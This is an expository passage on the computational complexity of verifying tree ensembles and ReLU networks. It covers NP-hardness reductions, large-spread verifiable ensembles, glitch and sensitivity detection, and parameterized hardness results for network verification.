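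*On $\ell_p$-norm Robustness of Ensemble Decision Stumps and Trees* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) studies other measures of change. The L0 measure counts how many features change, however far each one moves. Verifying stumps is also easy under L0, because a program can compute the most damage each feature can do, sort the features and take the worst few. Verification is hard under L1 and L2 (ordinary straight-line distance), because the attacker has to divide a limited amount of change among the features. Moving a feature across a threshold uses up some of that amount, depending on the distance to the threshold, and changes the output. Choosing which thresholds to cross for the greatest total effect within the limit is the knapsack problem, which is NP-complete. Wang and colleagues prove that verifying stumps is NP-complete for every Lp measure with $p$ strictly between zero and infinity.

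| Model | L-infinity | L0 | L1, L2 and other Lp |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single tree | Linear | Linear | Linear |
| Ensemble of one-split trees | Polynomial | Polynomial | NP-complete |
| Ensemble of deeper trees | NP-complete | NP-complete | NP-complete |

Ensembles of deeper trees are hard to verify because tests in different trees can conflict, as in the 3-SAT construction. Stump ensembles have no such conflicts, but they are still hard to verify under L1 because changes to different features share one perturbation budget. Other ensembles without conflicts may have the same problem.

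### Voting ensembles that are easy to verify

One response to these results is to train only ensembles that are easy to verify, which Calzavara and colleagues (2023) call verifiable learning. Their ensembles decide by majority vote and are "large-spread", a condition that rules out conflicts between trees. Let $k$ be the largest change the attacker can make, called ε in earlier sections. An ensemble is large-spread for $k$ if, whenever two different trees test the same feature, their thresholds differ by more than $2k$. Thresholds within one tree can be arbitrarily close.

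Suppose three trees test $x_1$ against the thresholds 10, 12 and 17, and all three vote correctly at $x_1 = 11$. An attacker who can change $x_1$ by at most $k = 2$ can flip the first tree's vote by lowering $x_1$ to 10, or the second's by raising it above 12, but no value flips both. At least two trees always vote correctly, so the ensemble is robust although two of its trees are not. A verifier that checked each tree separately and counted the failures would report an attack that doesn't exist. The thresholds 12 and 17 can't cause this error because they are more than 4 apart, so no value of $x_1$ is within 2 of both.

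In a large-spread ensemble, if changing any feature by up to $k$ moves it across a threshold in one tree, the change crosses no threshold for that feature in any other tree. The smallest attacks on different trees therefore change different features, so an attacker can combine them all without interference.

The verifier uses the single-tree algorithm to find the smallest input change that flips each tree, sorts the trees by the size of that change, and combines the smallest changes that flip a bare majority. The ensemble is robust if the combined change is larger than $k$. Suppose $k = 1$ and an attacker can flip four of five trees, each by moving one feature, with changes of 0.2, 0.3, 0.6 and 0.9. The attacker must flip three trees for a majority. Under L-infinity, the combined change is the largest of the three smallest changes, 0.6, so the attack succeeds. Under L1, those three changes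 add up to 1.1, so it fails. For $m$ trees with $N$ nodes in total, the procedure takes O($N + m \log m$) time, for one pass over the nodes plus the sort.

Ordinary training does not produce large-spread ensembles. In the forests that Calzavara and colleagues examined, every pair of trees violated the condition, apparently because the trees reused the same important features and thresholds. Choosing a large-spread subset of a given size from an existing forest is NP-hard, so their training algorithm uses a heuristic. It trains more trees than it needs, repeatedly adds the tree with the fewest conflicting features, and pushes conflicting thresholds apart by random amounts until the condition holds or it gives up on that tree. It can also divide the features into groups and train a separate set of trees on each group, which makes larger ensembles possible. The heuristic can fail without undermining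 the guarantee, because it is easy to check whether the finished ensemble is large-spread.

The tests used forests with 101 trees of depth 6 on four two-class tasks. The table shows the results for the largest L-infinity change tried on each task. Robustness is the share of test inputs that the model classifies correctly and still classifies correctly under every allowed change. The results for ordinary forests are ranges because the verifier could not settle some inputs within a second.

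| Task | $k$ | Accuracy, ordinary | Accuracy, large-spread | Robustness, ordinary | Robustness, large-spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 2 or 6 | 0.015 | 99% | 99% | 62–72% | 94% |
| Fashion-MNIST, T-shirt or dress | 0.015 | 96% | 92% | 50–52% | 89% |
| REWEMA, malware or not | 0.015 | 98% | 88% | 78% | 88% |
| Webspam, spam or not | 0.0006 | 94% | 85% | 81% | 82% |

In most of the settings Calzavara and colleagues tested, the loss of accuracy was at most three percentage points, and they describe it as acceptable. But on malware, the error rate rose from 2% to 12%, and on Webspam, accuracy fell by nine points while robustness rose by one. The changes are also small. On MNIST, $k = 0.015$ is about four brightness levels, far below the 51 levels in the experiment by Chen and colleagues. The condition quickly becomes restrictive as $k$ grows. With pixels on a scale from 0 to 1, about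 30 trees can share a pixel at $k = 0.015$, but at $k = 0.2$ at most three can share one, because the thresholds have to be more than 0.4 apart.

Calzavara and colleagues verified the large-spread forest on the whole MNIST test set, about 4,200 images, in 129 seconds with 0.03 GB of memory. On the ordinary forest, SILVA, a leading verifier for ordinary ensembles, took 14,448 seconds and 64 GB and left 190 images unsettled. It still left 166 unsettled when allowed ten minutes per image. Because the two forests are different models, the comparison measures the combined gain from changing both the model and the verifier.

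### Boosted ensembles and the budget problem

In a majority vote, every tree counts the same, so the attacker picks the trees that need the smallest perturbations to flip. Boosted trees output numbers, and a large perturbation that affects one tree may move the total further than small ones that affect several others. *Verifiable Boosted Tree Ensembles* (Calzavara, Lucchese and colleagues, 2024) shows that the large-spread condition still makes verification easy under L-infinity. The perturbations for different trees do not add up under that norm, so the attacker can choose the most damaging reachable leaf in every tree. Adding up the damage gives the exact worst case in O($N$) time.

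Under L1, verification remains NP-hard even for large-spread boosted ensembles. The proof translates the subset-sum problem from the previous section. For example, the numbers 3, 5 and 6 each become a one-split tree with its own feature, which makes the ensemble large-spread. The tree for 3 outputs 3 if its feature is above 3 and 0 otherwise, and the other two work the same way. All three features start at ¼, so the total starts at 0. The ensemble outputs yes if the total reaches the target, and the attacker's L1 budget equals the target.

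Pushing a feature from ¼ past 3 costs 2.75, plus a step just over the threshold that can be as small as the attacker likes. The full list of options is short:

| Thresholds crossed | Total output | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 2.75 |
| 5 | 5 | 4.75 |
| 6 | 6 | 5.75 |
| 3 and 5 | 8 | 7.5 |
| 3 and 6 | 9 | 8.5 |
| 5 and 6 | 11 | 10.5 |
| 3, 5 and 6 | 14 | 13.25 |

With a target of 8, a perturbation of size 7.5 crosses the thresholds 3 and 5 and gives a total of 8, so an attack exists. With a target of 7, every perturbation of size at most 7 gives a total of 6 or less, so the ensemble is robust. This matches the subset-sum answers, since 3 + 5 = 8 and no selection adds up to 7.

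The starting value of ¼ makes the translation exact. It shortens the distance the attacker must move each selected feature by ¼, which leaves room for the small step past each threshold. These reductions add up to at most ¾, so a selection whose sum exceeds the target by 1 or more is still over the attacker's limit. For $m$ numbers, the starting value is $1/(m+1)$. The construction also illustrates why stumps are hard under L1, since each of its trees has a single split.

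A standard method for knapsack problems often works well in practice all the same. It goes through the trees one at a time and keeps a table of the greatest gain possible for each amount of budget. For each new tree and each amount, it considers leaving the tree alone or paying for one of its reachable leaves and spending the rest on earlier trees:

$$M[i, q] = \max\bigl(M[i-1, q],\ \max_{\text{leaves}}\ (M[i-1, q - \text{cost}] + \text{gain})\bigr).$$

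In the example, the costs in quarters are 11, 19 and 23 if we ignore the small steps. With the first two trees, the best gain is 3 for a budget of at least 11, 5 for at least 19 and 8 for at least 30. The third tree makes a gain of 6 possible with a budget of at least 23, and 9 with at least 34. For a target of 8, the budget is 32 quarters, which is enough for a gain of 8. For a target of 7, the budget is 28, which is enough for a gain of only 6. The method never has to list the $2^m$ selections.

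The table needs a column for each unit of budget, so each extra decimal digit of precision makes it ten times larger. This growth is why the method does not contradict the hardness result. A verifier can limit the precision by rounding costs down and the budget up, which may cause false alarms but never missed attacks. Wang and colleagues use a similar rounded table to verify stumps.

Under L0, the table never needs more columns than there are features, so the method takes polynomial time. But Calzavara and colleagues list L0 among the NP-hard cases. Their construction for L0 uses $s$ features to represent the number $s$, so the number of features is exponential in the number of digits of $s$, and the construction doesn't establish NP-hardness.

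Their experiments suggest that boosting makes the large-spread condition easier to satisfy, perhaps because each new tree can compensate for the weaknesses of earlier ones. The training algorithm is a small extension of LightGBM, a popular boosting library. Once a tree uses a threshold, later trees may not use any conflicting threshold on that feature. On MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and Webspam, the L-infinity models were as accurate as ordinary ones to the nearest percentage point, and the L0 and L1 models lost at most three points. Robustness was usually as good or better, but on Fashion-MNIST with an L1 budget of 0.15, it fell from 72% to 66%.

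The speed-up depended on the task. For ensembles of equal size and 500 test inputs, verification time at the largest L-infinity change fell from 3,448 seconds to 4 on Fashion-MNIST and from 2,142 seconds to 4 on Webspam. On MNIST, both verifiers took 3 seconds at that change, and at the smallest change SILVA was faster on the ordinary ensemble, taking 1 second against the other verifier's 13. Calzavara and colleagues have no clear explanation for this. The MNIST result shows that an ordinary boosted ensemble can be easy to verify, but a developer cannot assume in advance that it will be.

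### Glitches and sensitivity

A robustness score depends on which inputs are in the test set. In *Beyond Robustness* (Calzavara, Cazzaro and colleagues, 2021), a small tree is robust on 70% of one test set but 40% of a slightly different one. The paper proposes a stricter property, resilience, which also requires stable decisions for every possible input near a test input. Recent work searches the entire input space for particular kinds of misbehaviour.

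*Glitches in Decision Tree Ensemble Models* (Chandra, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) looks for places where the output swings one way and back again as a single feature rises slightly. For example, an admissions model might reject applicants with grades of 8.6 and 8.7 but accept an otherwise identical one with 8.65. Any admissions cut-off makes a model non-robust nearby, which is often intended, but a reversal within such a small range is harder to justify. In a breast-cancer model that Chandra and colleagues trained, the predicted likelihood of malignancy dropped sharply and then recovered over a tiny range of one measurement of cell shape. Three oncologists independently confirmed this was an anomaly.

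The size of a glitch is the smaller of the two jumps in output, divided by the distance between the outermost inputs. Deciding whether an ensemble has a glitch above a given size is NP-complete, even for trees of depth 4. The proof reuses clause trees and adds one control feature at the root of each. Raising this feature produces a large enough glitch only if some assignment satisfies every clause.

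Chandra and colleagues find glitches by extending the mixed-integer program of Kantchelian and colleagues with three copies of its variables, one for each input in the glitch. Their tool, Vikriti, found glitches in almost every model they examined from the literature. The search for the largest glitch finished within 5,000 seconds for 10 of 15 models, taking from about a hundredth of a second to 74 minutes. For the other five, the solver returned a glitch but could not prove that it was the largest.

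An ensemble is sensitive to a set of features if changing only those features can change its output substantially, which would violate a numerical version of the fairness property from the first section. To check for sensitivity, a verifier has to search over pairs of inputs, with neither input fixed in advance. Naik, Garg and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Sensitivity for Tree Ensembles*, report that earlier researchers proved this problem NP-hard and built solvers that can find a sensitive pair in fairly large ensembles. A single pair doesn't show how common sensitivity is, so Naik, Garg and colleagues use counting to measure it.

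The thresholds of an ensemble divide the input space into regions with constant output. In an example by Naik and colleagues, two trees use two thresholds on each of two features, which gives nine regions. In one place, moving the sensitive feature across one threshold changes the output from −15 to 70. If a change of more than 80 counts as substantial, two of the nine regions are sensitive.

For larger ensembles, the tool XCount takes each relevant pair of settings for the sensitive features and removes the tree branches that contradict them. It then builds a decision diagram of the difference between the two outputs, with numbers at its leaves, and counts the settings of the other features that make the difference too large. The same region can be counted for several pairs, so XCount uses random sampling to estimate the size of the union of these regions. The experiments used parameters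 that guarantee an estimate within 10% of the true count with at least 90% probability.

XCount solved 1,552 of 3,194 test problems within 30 minutes and 4 GB of memory each, while the next best method solved 721. The ensembles had only 10 to 100 trees with depths of 3 to 6, so counting is still infeasible for many models of ordinary size. A count of sensitive regions also doesn't show how many people are affected, because regions differ in size and some may contain no realistic applicant. Naik and colleagues suggest that a regulator might require a credit model to be sensitive on at most 1% of the input space, but 1% of the regions could affect far more or far fewer than 1% of the people who apply.

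## Why exact verification of ReLU networks is NP-complete

A ReLU network, like a tree ensemble, combines many simple parts, called units. Each unit computes a weighted sum $z$ of its inputs, which may include a constant. If $z$ is positive, the unit is active and outputs $z$. Otherwise it is inactive and outputs 0. Once we know which units are active, the whole network becomes a linear function, which is easy to verify. Verification is hard because there are so many possible combinations of active and inactive units.

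### Linear regions

One of Bollig's examples is a network that computes the larger of two numbers. It has three units,

$$A = \max(0, x_1 - x_2), \qquad B = \max(0, x_2), \qquad C = \max(0, -x_2),$$

and outputs $A + B - C$. Since $B - C$ always equals $x_2$, the output is $x_1$ if $x_1 > x_2$ and $x_2$ otherwise.

An activation pattern is a combination of active and inactive units that some input produces. The three units have eight combinations, but $B$ and $C$ are never active together, so only six are activation patterns. The inputs that share a pattern form a region with flat sides, and the network is linear on each region. Two of the six regions lie within the line $x_2 = 0$, and the other four cover the rest of the plane. These four regions have only two different linear functions between them, so the number of "linear regions" depends on how the term is defined. *The Computational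 Complexity of Counting Linear Regions in ReLU Neural Networks* (Stargalla, Hertrich and Reichman, 2025) identifies six non-equivalent definitions in use. The definition based on activation patterns is the most relevant to verification, because exact verifiers search through these patterns.

A network with $s$ units has at most $2^s$ patterns. If it has one hidden layer, so that every unit reads the input directly, each unit switches on or off along a flat boundary, which is a line for two inputs and a plane for three. *On the number of response regions of deep feed forward networks* (2013) therefore treats the count as a classic problem in geometry, that of finding how many pieces a given number of flat cuts can produce. For $n_1$ units and $n_0$ inputs, the maximum, as given in *On the Number of Linear Functions Composing Deep Neural Network* (2020), is

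$$\sum_{i=0}^{n_0} \binom{n_1}{i}.$$

Ten units on two inputs give at most 1 + 10 + 45 = 56 regions, far fewer than $2^{10} = 1{,}024$. But 300 units on a 784-pixel image can produce all $2^{300}$ patterns, about $2 \times 10^{90}$.

Extra layers can multiply the regions even when there are few inputs. The function $2\max(0, x) - 4\max(0, x - \tfrac12)$ uses two units. It rises from 0 to 1 as $x$ goes from 0 to ½, then falls back to 0 at $x = 1$. Feeding its output into a copy of itself gives two peaks, and a third copy gives four. Ten copies use 20 units and have 1,024 linear pieces between 0 and 1, while 20 units in a single layer would give at most 21 pieces. *On the Number of Linear Regions of Deep Neural Networks* (2014) proves that, for a fixed number of inputs, the maximum number of regions grows exponentially with the number of layers but only polynomially with their width.

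A verifier for a single decision tree can list all the leaves, but a list of a network's regions may be exponentially long. Stargalla and colleagues prove that even counting the regions is #P-hard for networks with one hidden layer. For networks with two hidden layers, they show that even deciding whether the function has more than one linear piece is NP-hard.

### Membership in NP

Sälzer and Lange (2021), in *Reachability Is NP-Complete Even for the Simplest Neural Networks*, use an activation pattern as the evidence for a yes to the violation question, which takes only one bit per unit. A violating input would also be evidence, but it is a list of real numbers, which could have too many digits to count as short evidence.

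To check a proposed pattern, a program replaces each unit, with weighted sum $z$ and output $y$, by linear conditions:

- if the pattern marks the unit as active, $z \ge 0$ and $y = z$;
- if the pattern marks it as inactive, $z \le 0$ and $y = 0$.

The program then adds the inequalities that describe the allowed inputs and the forbidden outputs. The result is a linear program, a system of linear inequalities over real variables, which known algorithms solve in polynomial time. A solution gives a violating input. Conversely, any violating input has some activation pattern, and the linear program for that pattern has a solution.

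Suppose we want to verify that Bollig's network never outputs more than 2 when both inputs are between 0 and 2. If $A$ and $B$ are active and $C$ is not, the output is $x_1$, which is at most 2. If only $B$ is active, the output is $x_2$, also at most 2. The other six combinations can only occur when $x_2$ is 0, and the output still never exceeds 2, so the property holds. This proof had to cover all eight combinations, although a single one that allowed an output above 2 would have been enough to refute the property.

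A violating input is sufficient evidence after all. *Reachability In Simple Neural Networks* (Sälzer and Lange, 2022) fills the gap with a standard fact about linear programs: if one with rational coefficients has an optimal solution, it has one whose length is polynomial in the size of the program. Wurm adds that the argument is a special case of a theorem Sontag proved in 1985 about logical formulas with addition of real numbers.

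### Hardness with four units per clause

To show that the violation question is also NP-hard, we need to translate 3-SAT formulas into networks. Let each variable be an input between 0 and 1. A literal is a variable or its negation, so its value is $x$ or $1 - x$. A natural first attempt turns a clause whose literals have values $a$, $b$ and $c$ into

$$1 - \max(0,\ 1 - a - b - c).$$

If the inputs are all 0 or 1, this gives 1 when the clause holds and 0 when it fails, so adding up the clause outputs counts how many hold. The translation fails for fractional inputs. If every input is ½, then $a + b + c = 1.5$ and every clause outputs 1, even in the unsatisfiable eight-clause formula from the first section. We can't restrict the inputs to 0 and 1, because the property describes the allowed inputs by a list of linear inequalities, and if both 0 and 1 satisfy such a list, so does everything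 in between.

Soltanalian (2026), in *Random Parameter Noise Does Not Make Exact ReLU Verification Easy*, solves this with four units per clause:

$$\tfrac23\Bigl[\max(0, a - \tfrac12) + \max(0, b - \tfrac12) + \max(0, c - \tfrac12)\Bigr] - \max\Bigl(0,\ \tfrac{a+b+c}{3} - \tfrac13\Bigr).$$

The units in square brackets reward true literals. The remaining one, the overflow unit, cancels the excess reward when more than one literal is true. For the clause "$x$ or $y$ or $z$", the values are:

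| Input $(x, y, z)$ | Reward | Overflow | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0, 0) | 1/3 | 0 | 1/3 |
| (1, 1, 0) | 2/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| (1, 1, 1) | 1 | 2/3 | 1/3 |
| (0, 0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| (½, ½, ½) | 0 | 1/6 | −1/6 |

The network adds up the outputs for all $m$ clauses. If the inputs are all 0 or 1, the total is a third of the number of clauses that hold. Soltanalian proves that fractional inputs can't do better, so the maximum over all inputs between 0 and 1 is

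$$\frac{m - u}{3},$$

where $u$ is the smallest number of clauses that any assignment leaves unsatisfied.

### Why fractional inputs cannot cheat

The proof shows that rounding every input to 0 or 1 never lowers the output. Let $\delta_a$ be the distance from $a$ to the nearer of 0 and 1. Then

$$\tfrac23 \max(0, a - \tfrac12) = \tfrac13(a - \delta_a).$$

If $a$ is at most ½, then $\delta_a = a$ and both sides are 0. If $a$ is larger, then $\delta_a = 1 - a$ and both sides are $(2a - 1)/3$. Write $L$ for the average of the three literal values and $D$ for the sum of their three distances. The total reward is then $L - D/3$, and subtracting the overflow gives the clause's output as

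$$\min(L, \tfrac13) - \tfrac{D}{3}.$$

The clause can therefore earn at most 1/3, and it pays a penalty for every fractional literal.

We now round each input to the nearer of 0 and 1, with ½ going up to 1. If the clause holds after rounding, its output becomes 1/3, the most it could have been before. If the clause fails after rounding, its output becomes 0. In that case all three literals were at most ½ before rounding, so each value equalled its distance from 0. It follows that $L = D/3$, so the output before rounding was $\min(D/3, \tfrac13) - D/3$, which is never positive. Rounding therefore never lowers the clause's output.

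For example, the input (0.4, 0.4, 0.4) rounds to (0, 0, 0), which makes "$x$ or $y$ or $z$" false. The first attempt gives this input full credit because its values add up to 1.2. With four units, the clause's output is 1/3 − 0.4, or about −0.07.

The eight-clause formula gives a maximum of 7/3, since every assignment leaves exactly one clause unsatisfied. Soltanalian also tested the general formula for the maximum on 18 random 3-SAT instances with up to 47 clauses. An exact optimiser found the predicted maximum each time, up to rounding error.

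This shows that robustness is hard to verify. Let the network answer yes if its output is above $m/3 - 1/6$. At the input where every feature is ½, the output is $-m/6$, so the answer is no. The inputs between 0 and 1 form the L-infinity ball of radius ½ around this input. If the formula is satisfiable, some corner of the ball gives $m/3$ and flips the answer. Otherwise the output is at most $(m-1)/3$, which is below the threshold. An attacker can therefore flip the answer exactly when the formula is satisfiable, and rescaling the inputs gives the same result for any other radius ε. The network needs only one hidden layer of $4m$ units, each with at most three inputs. Soltanalian's result on noisy weights, mentioned in the first section, is based on this construction.

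Other reductions use different methods to keep fractional inputs from producing false solutions. In Wurm's network, which has two hidden layers, a literal contributes nothing until its value exceeds ½. Soltanalian also describes a network based on the max-cut problem, which asks how to divide the points of a graph into two groups so that as many links as possible run between them. Each point becomes an input between 0 and 1, and for each link, two units compute $|x_i - x_j|$. If all inputs but one are fixed, the output is a sum of V-shaped functions of the remaining input, so it is highest at 0 or 1. Each input can therefore be moved to 0 or 1 in turn without lowering the output, so the maximum output equals the size of the largest cut.

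### Reluplex and the repaired proof

The claim that verifying ReLU networks is NP-complete goes back to *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017). The paper presents a verifier of the same name, tested on 45 prototype networks for a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Each network had 300 ReLUs, so splitting every unit into two cases could produce $2^{300}$ subproblems.

Their hardness proof uses the simple clause formula that fails at ½. To keep fractional inputs out, it also computes

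$$\max(0,\ t - x) + \max(0,\ x - 1 + t)$$

for each input $x$ and a tiny number $t$, and requires the result to be between 0 and $t$. This was supposed to force $x$ to within $t$ of 0 or 1. Sälzer and Lange noticed that every $x$ between 0 and 1 meets the requirement. At $x = ½$, for instance, both terms are 0. The input with ½ everywhere then passes every test, so the construction as published makes every formula look satisfiable. The proof of membership in NP had a flaw too, because it used violating inputs as evidence without bounding their length.

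Sälzer and Lange saw no reason to doubt the claim itself, and they repaired both halves of the proof. Their replacement test requires

$$\max(0,\ \tfrac12 - x) + \max(0,\ x - \tfrac12) = \tfrac12.$$

The left-hand side is the distance from $x$ to ½, so 0 and 1 are the only inputs between 0 and 1 that satisfy the condition. Katz and colleagues independently fixed the NP-hardness part of the proof in a longer version of their paper.

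Sälzer and Lange also proved that the problem remains NP-hard even for networks with one hidden layer and one output. It is also NP-hard for deeper networks whose weights and constants are limited to zero, one positive number and one negative number. A developer therefore can't avoid NP-hardness just by using a shallow network or coarse weights.

### Evidence of safety

*Iterated Narrow Networks* (2026) points out that when complete verifiers such as Marabou and α,β-CROWN certify a network, they answer the safety question, which is the coNP-complete complement of the violation question.

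If every safe network had a polynomial-length proof of safety that a machine could check in polynomial time, NP would equal coNP, and every unsatisfiable formula would have a short proof of unsatisfiability. Most complexity theorists expect that NP ≠ coNP. If they are right, then for any polynomial bound in the size of the network, some safe networks have no proof of safety that short. NP ≠ coNP is a stronger assumption than P ≠ NP, because short proofs might always exist but be hard to find.

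Checking every combination of active and inactive units always works, but for 300 units it means solving about $2 \times 10^{90}$ linear programs. Individual networks can have much shorter proofs. Katz and colleagues proved several properties of the aircraft networks, and they report that their solver could often ignore many of the ReLUs.

### The same difficulty as in tree ensembles

Like the clause trees in the previous section, the groups of four ReLUs are easy to analyse one at a time, but they share inputs, so they may not all reach their maximum values at once. For the eight-clause formula, adding up the separate maximum values gives 8 for the trees and 8/3 for the network, while the true maximum totals are 7 and 7/3.

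The network needs the penalty for fractional inputs because its output changes continuously, so an input of 0.4 could otherwise count as partly true. A tree doesn't need the penalty because it sends that input down one branch or the other.

A network with one hidden layer and one output is easy to verify under L-infinity if each ReLU reads a single input, as is an ensemble of one-split trees. But Sälzer and Lange show that even when each ReLU reads a single input, the problem is NP-hard if the property can constrain several outputs at once. Each output can then add up the three literals of one clause, and the property can require all the clauses to hold at once.

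## Which restrictions on a network make verification easier

ReLU networks stay hard to verify even when they have only one hidden layer or when their weights take only three different values. Several other restrictions, such as narrow layers or smooth units, don't help either. A few restrictions do help, mostly by limiting the number of linear regions or the ways an input can affect the output.

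### Shallow networks

Having only one hidden layer does make some questions other than robustness easy. The function of such a network bends only along flat boundaries, one for each hidden unit, and every boundary runs across the whole input space. Bends can cancel only if several units share a boundary. A program can therefore check in polynomial time whether the network outputs 0 on every input. It groups the units by boundary, checks that the bends in each group cancel, and then checks that the remaining linear function is zero. *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* (Froese, Grillo and colleagues, 2026) explains that the same question is NP-hard for networks with two hidden layers.

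The easy case is useful for checking the equivalence property from the first section. If two networks have one hidden layer each, the network that runs both side by side and subtracts one output from the other also has one hidden layer. The two original networks agree everywhere exactly when this difference is always 0, so a program can check equivalence over the whole input space quickly.

### Narrow networks

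The 3-SAT construction in the previous section needs a wide layer, with four units for every clause. *Fractal Gadgets for Neural Networks* (Bournez, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) proves that the violation question is still NP-complete for deep networks with four units per layer and a single input between 0 and 1.

The single input has to hold a whole assignment of true and false, so the construction writes the assignment as a base-4 number, with the digit 1 for true and 3 for false. "True, false" becomes 0.13, which is 1/4 + 3/16 = 7/16. No assignment is encoded as a number between ½ and ¾, so the network can read the first digit with a function that equals 1 up to ½, rises in a straight line to 3 at ¾, and stays at 3 after that. Binary digits wouldn't work, because the function would have to jump at ½ and the output of a ReLU network is continuous. After reading the digit, the network multiplies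 the input by 4 and subtracts the digit, which moves the next digit to the front: 4 × 7/16 − 1 = 3/4, or 0.3 in base 4.

The network checks the clauses one at a time, rereading the digits for each. It only has to store the input and a record of which clauses have failed, so adding clauses makes the network deeper but not wider. Three units per layer are enough if the input is a valid encoding.

A verifier, however, has to consider every number between 0 and 1, and most of them encode nothing, such as 0.6, which is 0.2121… in base 4. Bournez and colleagues therefore add a small block that removes the leading digit and outputs 1 for most numbers where that digit is invalid. After $n$ repetitions, the result is 0 on all $2^n$ valid encodings. Because the network is continuous, the result must also be 0 at some other points, but these all lie extremely close to shorter encodings, and a further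 block fills in the missing digits. The fourth unit carries the result of the validity check through the remaining layers. The finished network outputs 0 on some input if the formula is satisfiable, and otherwise always outputs at least ½.

Verification is easy for a network with one unit per layer, because the output either never falls or never rises as the input increases and has only polynomially many linear pieces. The complexity of verification is an open problem for networks with two or three units per layer and an arbitrary input between 0 and 1.

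### Few inputs

The narrow construction has one input, so a small number of inputs doesn't help on its own. It does help if the number of layers is also fixed. Suppose a network has $d$ inputs and $\ell$ layers, counting the output layer, with at most $n$ units in each of the $\ell - 1$ hidden layers. The boundaries of the first hidden layer cut the input space into about $n^d$ regions at most. Within each region, everything that the second hidden layer receives is linear, so its boundaries cut the region into at most about $n^d$ smaller ones, and so on. A verifier can list all the regions and solve a linear program for each, in roughly

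$$n^{(\ell-1)d}$$

steps, times a polynomial. With 100 units in one hidden layer, there are at most 5,051 regions for two inputs, 79 million for five and 19 trillion for ten. With five inputs and six hidden layers of 50 units, the formula gives $50^{30}$, or about $10^{51}$.

The trouble is that $d$ appears in the exponent of $n$. A problem is fixed-parameter tractable in $d$ if some algorithm solves it in time $f(d) \cdot N^c$, where $N$ is the size of the description, $f$ can grow arbitrarily fast, and $c$ doesn't depend on $d$. For $n = 1{,}000$ and $d = 10$, $2^d n^3$ is about $10^{12}$, while $n^d$ is $10^{30}$.

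Froese and colleagues give strong evidence that network verification is not fixed-parameter tractable in the number of inputs. Their evidence uses the W-hierarchy, a series of classes W[1], W[2] and so on, which has the same role for fixed-parameter tractability as NP has for ordinary tractability. A typical W[1]-hard problem is to find a clique of size $k$, meaning $k$ nodes that are all joined to one another, in a graph of $n$ nodes. Trying every set of $k$ nodes takes about $n^k$ steps, and no known algorithm keeps $k$ out of the exponent of $n$. Higher levels allow more complicated conditions on the chosen items, with more alternating layers of AND and OR. Most experts believe that the hardest problems at every level are not fixed-parameter tractable.

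Verifying a network with $\ell$ layers is W[$\ell - 1$]-hard when parameterized by the number of inputs. Each extra hidden layer raises the level in the W hierarchy by one, since it can simulate another layer of ANDs or ORs. The proof is most delicate for a single hidden layer, because it must turn a search for $k$ nodes in a graph into a network with only about $k$ inputs, however large the graph is. By contrast, the usual reductions from 3-SAT use one input per variable.

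The proof starts from a version of the clique problem in which every node has one of $k$ colours and the clique must contain one node of each. Suppose the red nodes are numbered 1 and 2, the green nodes 4 and 8, and the blue nodes 13 and 21. The network has one input per colour, and its output is a sum of narrow spikes of height 1:

- The red input produces a spike at 1 and at 2, and the green and blue inputs do the same at their own nodes' numbers.
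- Each link produces a spike when the two inputs concerned add up to the right total. A link between nodes 2 and 4, for example, has its spike where red plus green equals 6.

No two pairs of these six numbers have the same sum, so a sum of 6 can only come from the link between nodes 2 and 4. If nodes 2, 4 and 21 are all linked to each other, the input (2, 4, 21) produces three node spikes and three link spikes, for an output of 6. If no three nodes are all linked to each other, at least one of the six contributions is 0 on every input, so the output is at most 5. This also holds for fractional inputs, because the spikes are narrow enough. Each spike takes three ReLUs, and each ReLU has at most two inputs and fairly small weights, so restricting a network to sparse connections and small weights doesn't make it easy to verify.

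Froese and colleagues also prove that, under the exponential-time hypothesis, listing the regions is essentially the best possible method. For a fixed number of layers, no algorithm has an exponent that grows more slowly than $d$. The hypothesis was refuted a month after their September 2026 paper, so this lower bound is no longer supported, but the refutation doesn't provide a faster way to verify networks. The W-hardness results still stand, because they need only the weaker assumption that some problems in W[1] are not fixed-parameter tractable.

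### Approximate answers

Froese and colleagues show that it is NP-hard to approximate a network's maximum output within any factor, even a factor of a million. In the clique example, subtracting 5 from the output makes the maximum 1 if the clique exists and at most 0 if it doesn't, so even a very rough approximation would distinguish the two cases.

That argument depends on moving the zero point, but the network with four units per clause leads to a similar conclusion without doing so. Its maximum is $m/3$ for a satisfiable formula with $m$ clauses. Johan Håstad proved a theorem, which Soltanalian uses, that it is NP-hard to tell satisfiable formulas from those in which every assignment violates at least a tenth of the clauses. For the latter, the maximum is at most 90% of $m/3$. Unless P = NP, every polynomial-time method for computing an upper bound, including any polynomial-time relaxation,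 must therefore overestimate the maximum of some networks by at least 11%.

Another shortcut uses the Lipschitz constant, the fastest rate at which a network's output can change relative to its input. If the output is 6 above the decision threshold and the constant is 2, no input change smaller than 3 can flip the decision. But Froese and colleagues show that computing this constant is NP-hard for networks with one hidden layer, and that approximating it within any factor is NP-hard for networks with two.

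### Smooth units and noisy weights

Replacing ReLU with a smooth function such as tanh removes the sharp corner but does not make exact verification easy. The problem then involves exponentials, and whether any algorithm can always solve it depends on contested hypotheses. Researchers therefore allow a tolerance δ. The verifier must answer yes if some input brings the output within δ of the forbidden region, and no if every output stays more than 2δ away. Otherwise, either answer is acceptable.

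*Iterated Narrow Networks* shows that this version is still NP-complete for networks with six units per layer. The proof starts from ReLU networks with four units per layer, whose outputs in the yes and no cases differ by a fixed margin. Four smooth units can copy the stored values almost exactly, and two more can approximate a ReLU closely enough to keep the errors within that margin. The result covers tanh, sigmoid, GELU and most other common activation functions, but not softmax or attention, which transformers use.

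Soltanalian's theorem about noisy weights, mentioned in the first section, holds for noise with a standard deviation of $2^{-11}$, about 0.0005, on weights between −1 and 1. For a formula with 600 clauses, the network's maximum is 200 if the formula is satisfiable and at most 180 if every assignment violates a tenth of the clauses. With a threshold of 190, noise has to shift the output by at least 10 to change the answer, and Soltanalian's bound on the total shift averages about 5. Both the margin and this average grow in proportion to the number of clauses, $m$, so the margin is larger than the average for networks of any size. The chance that noise changes the answer is at most $e^{-m/8}$.

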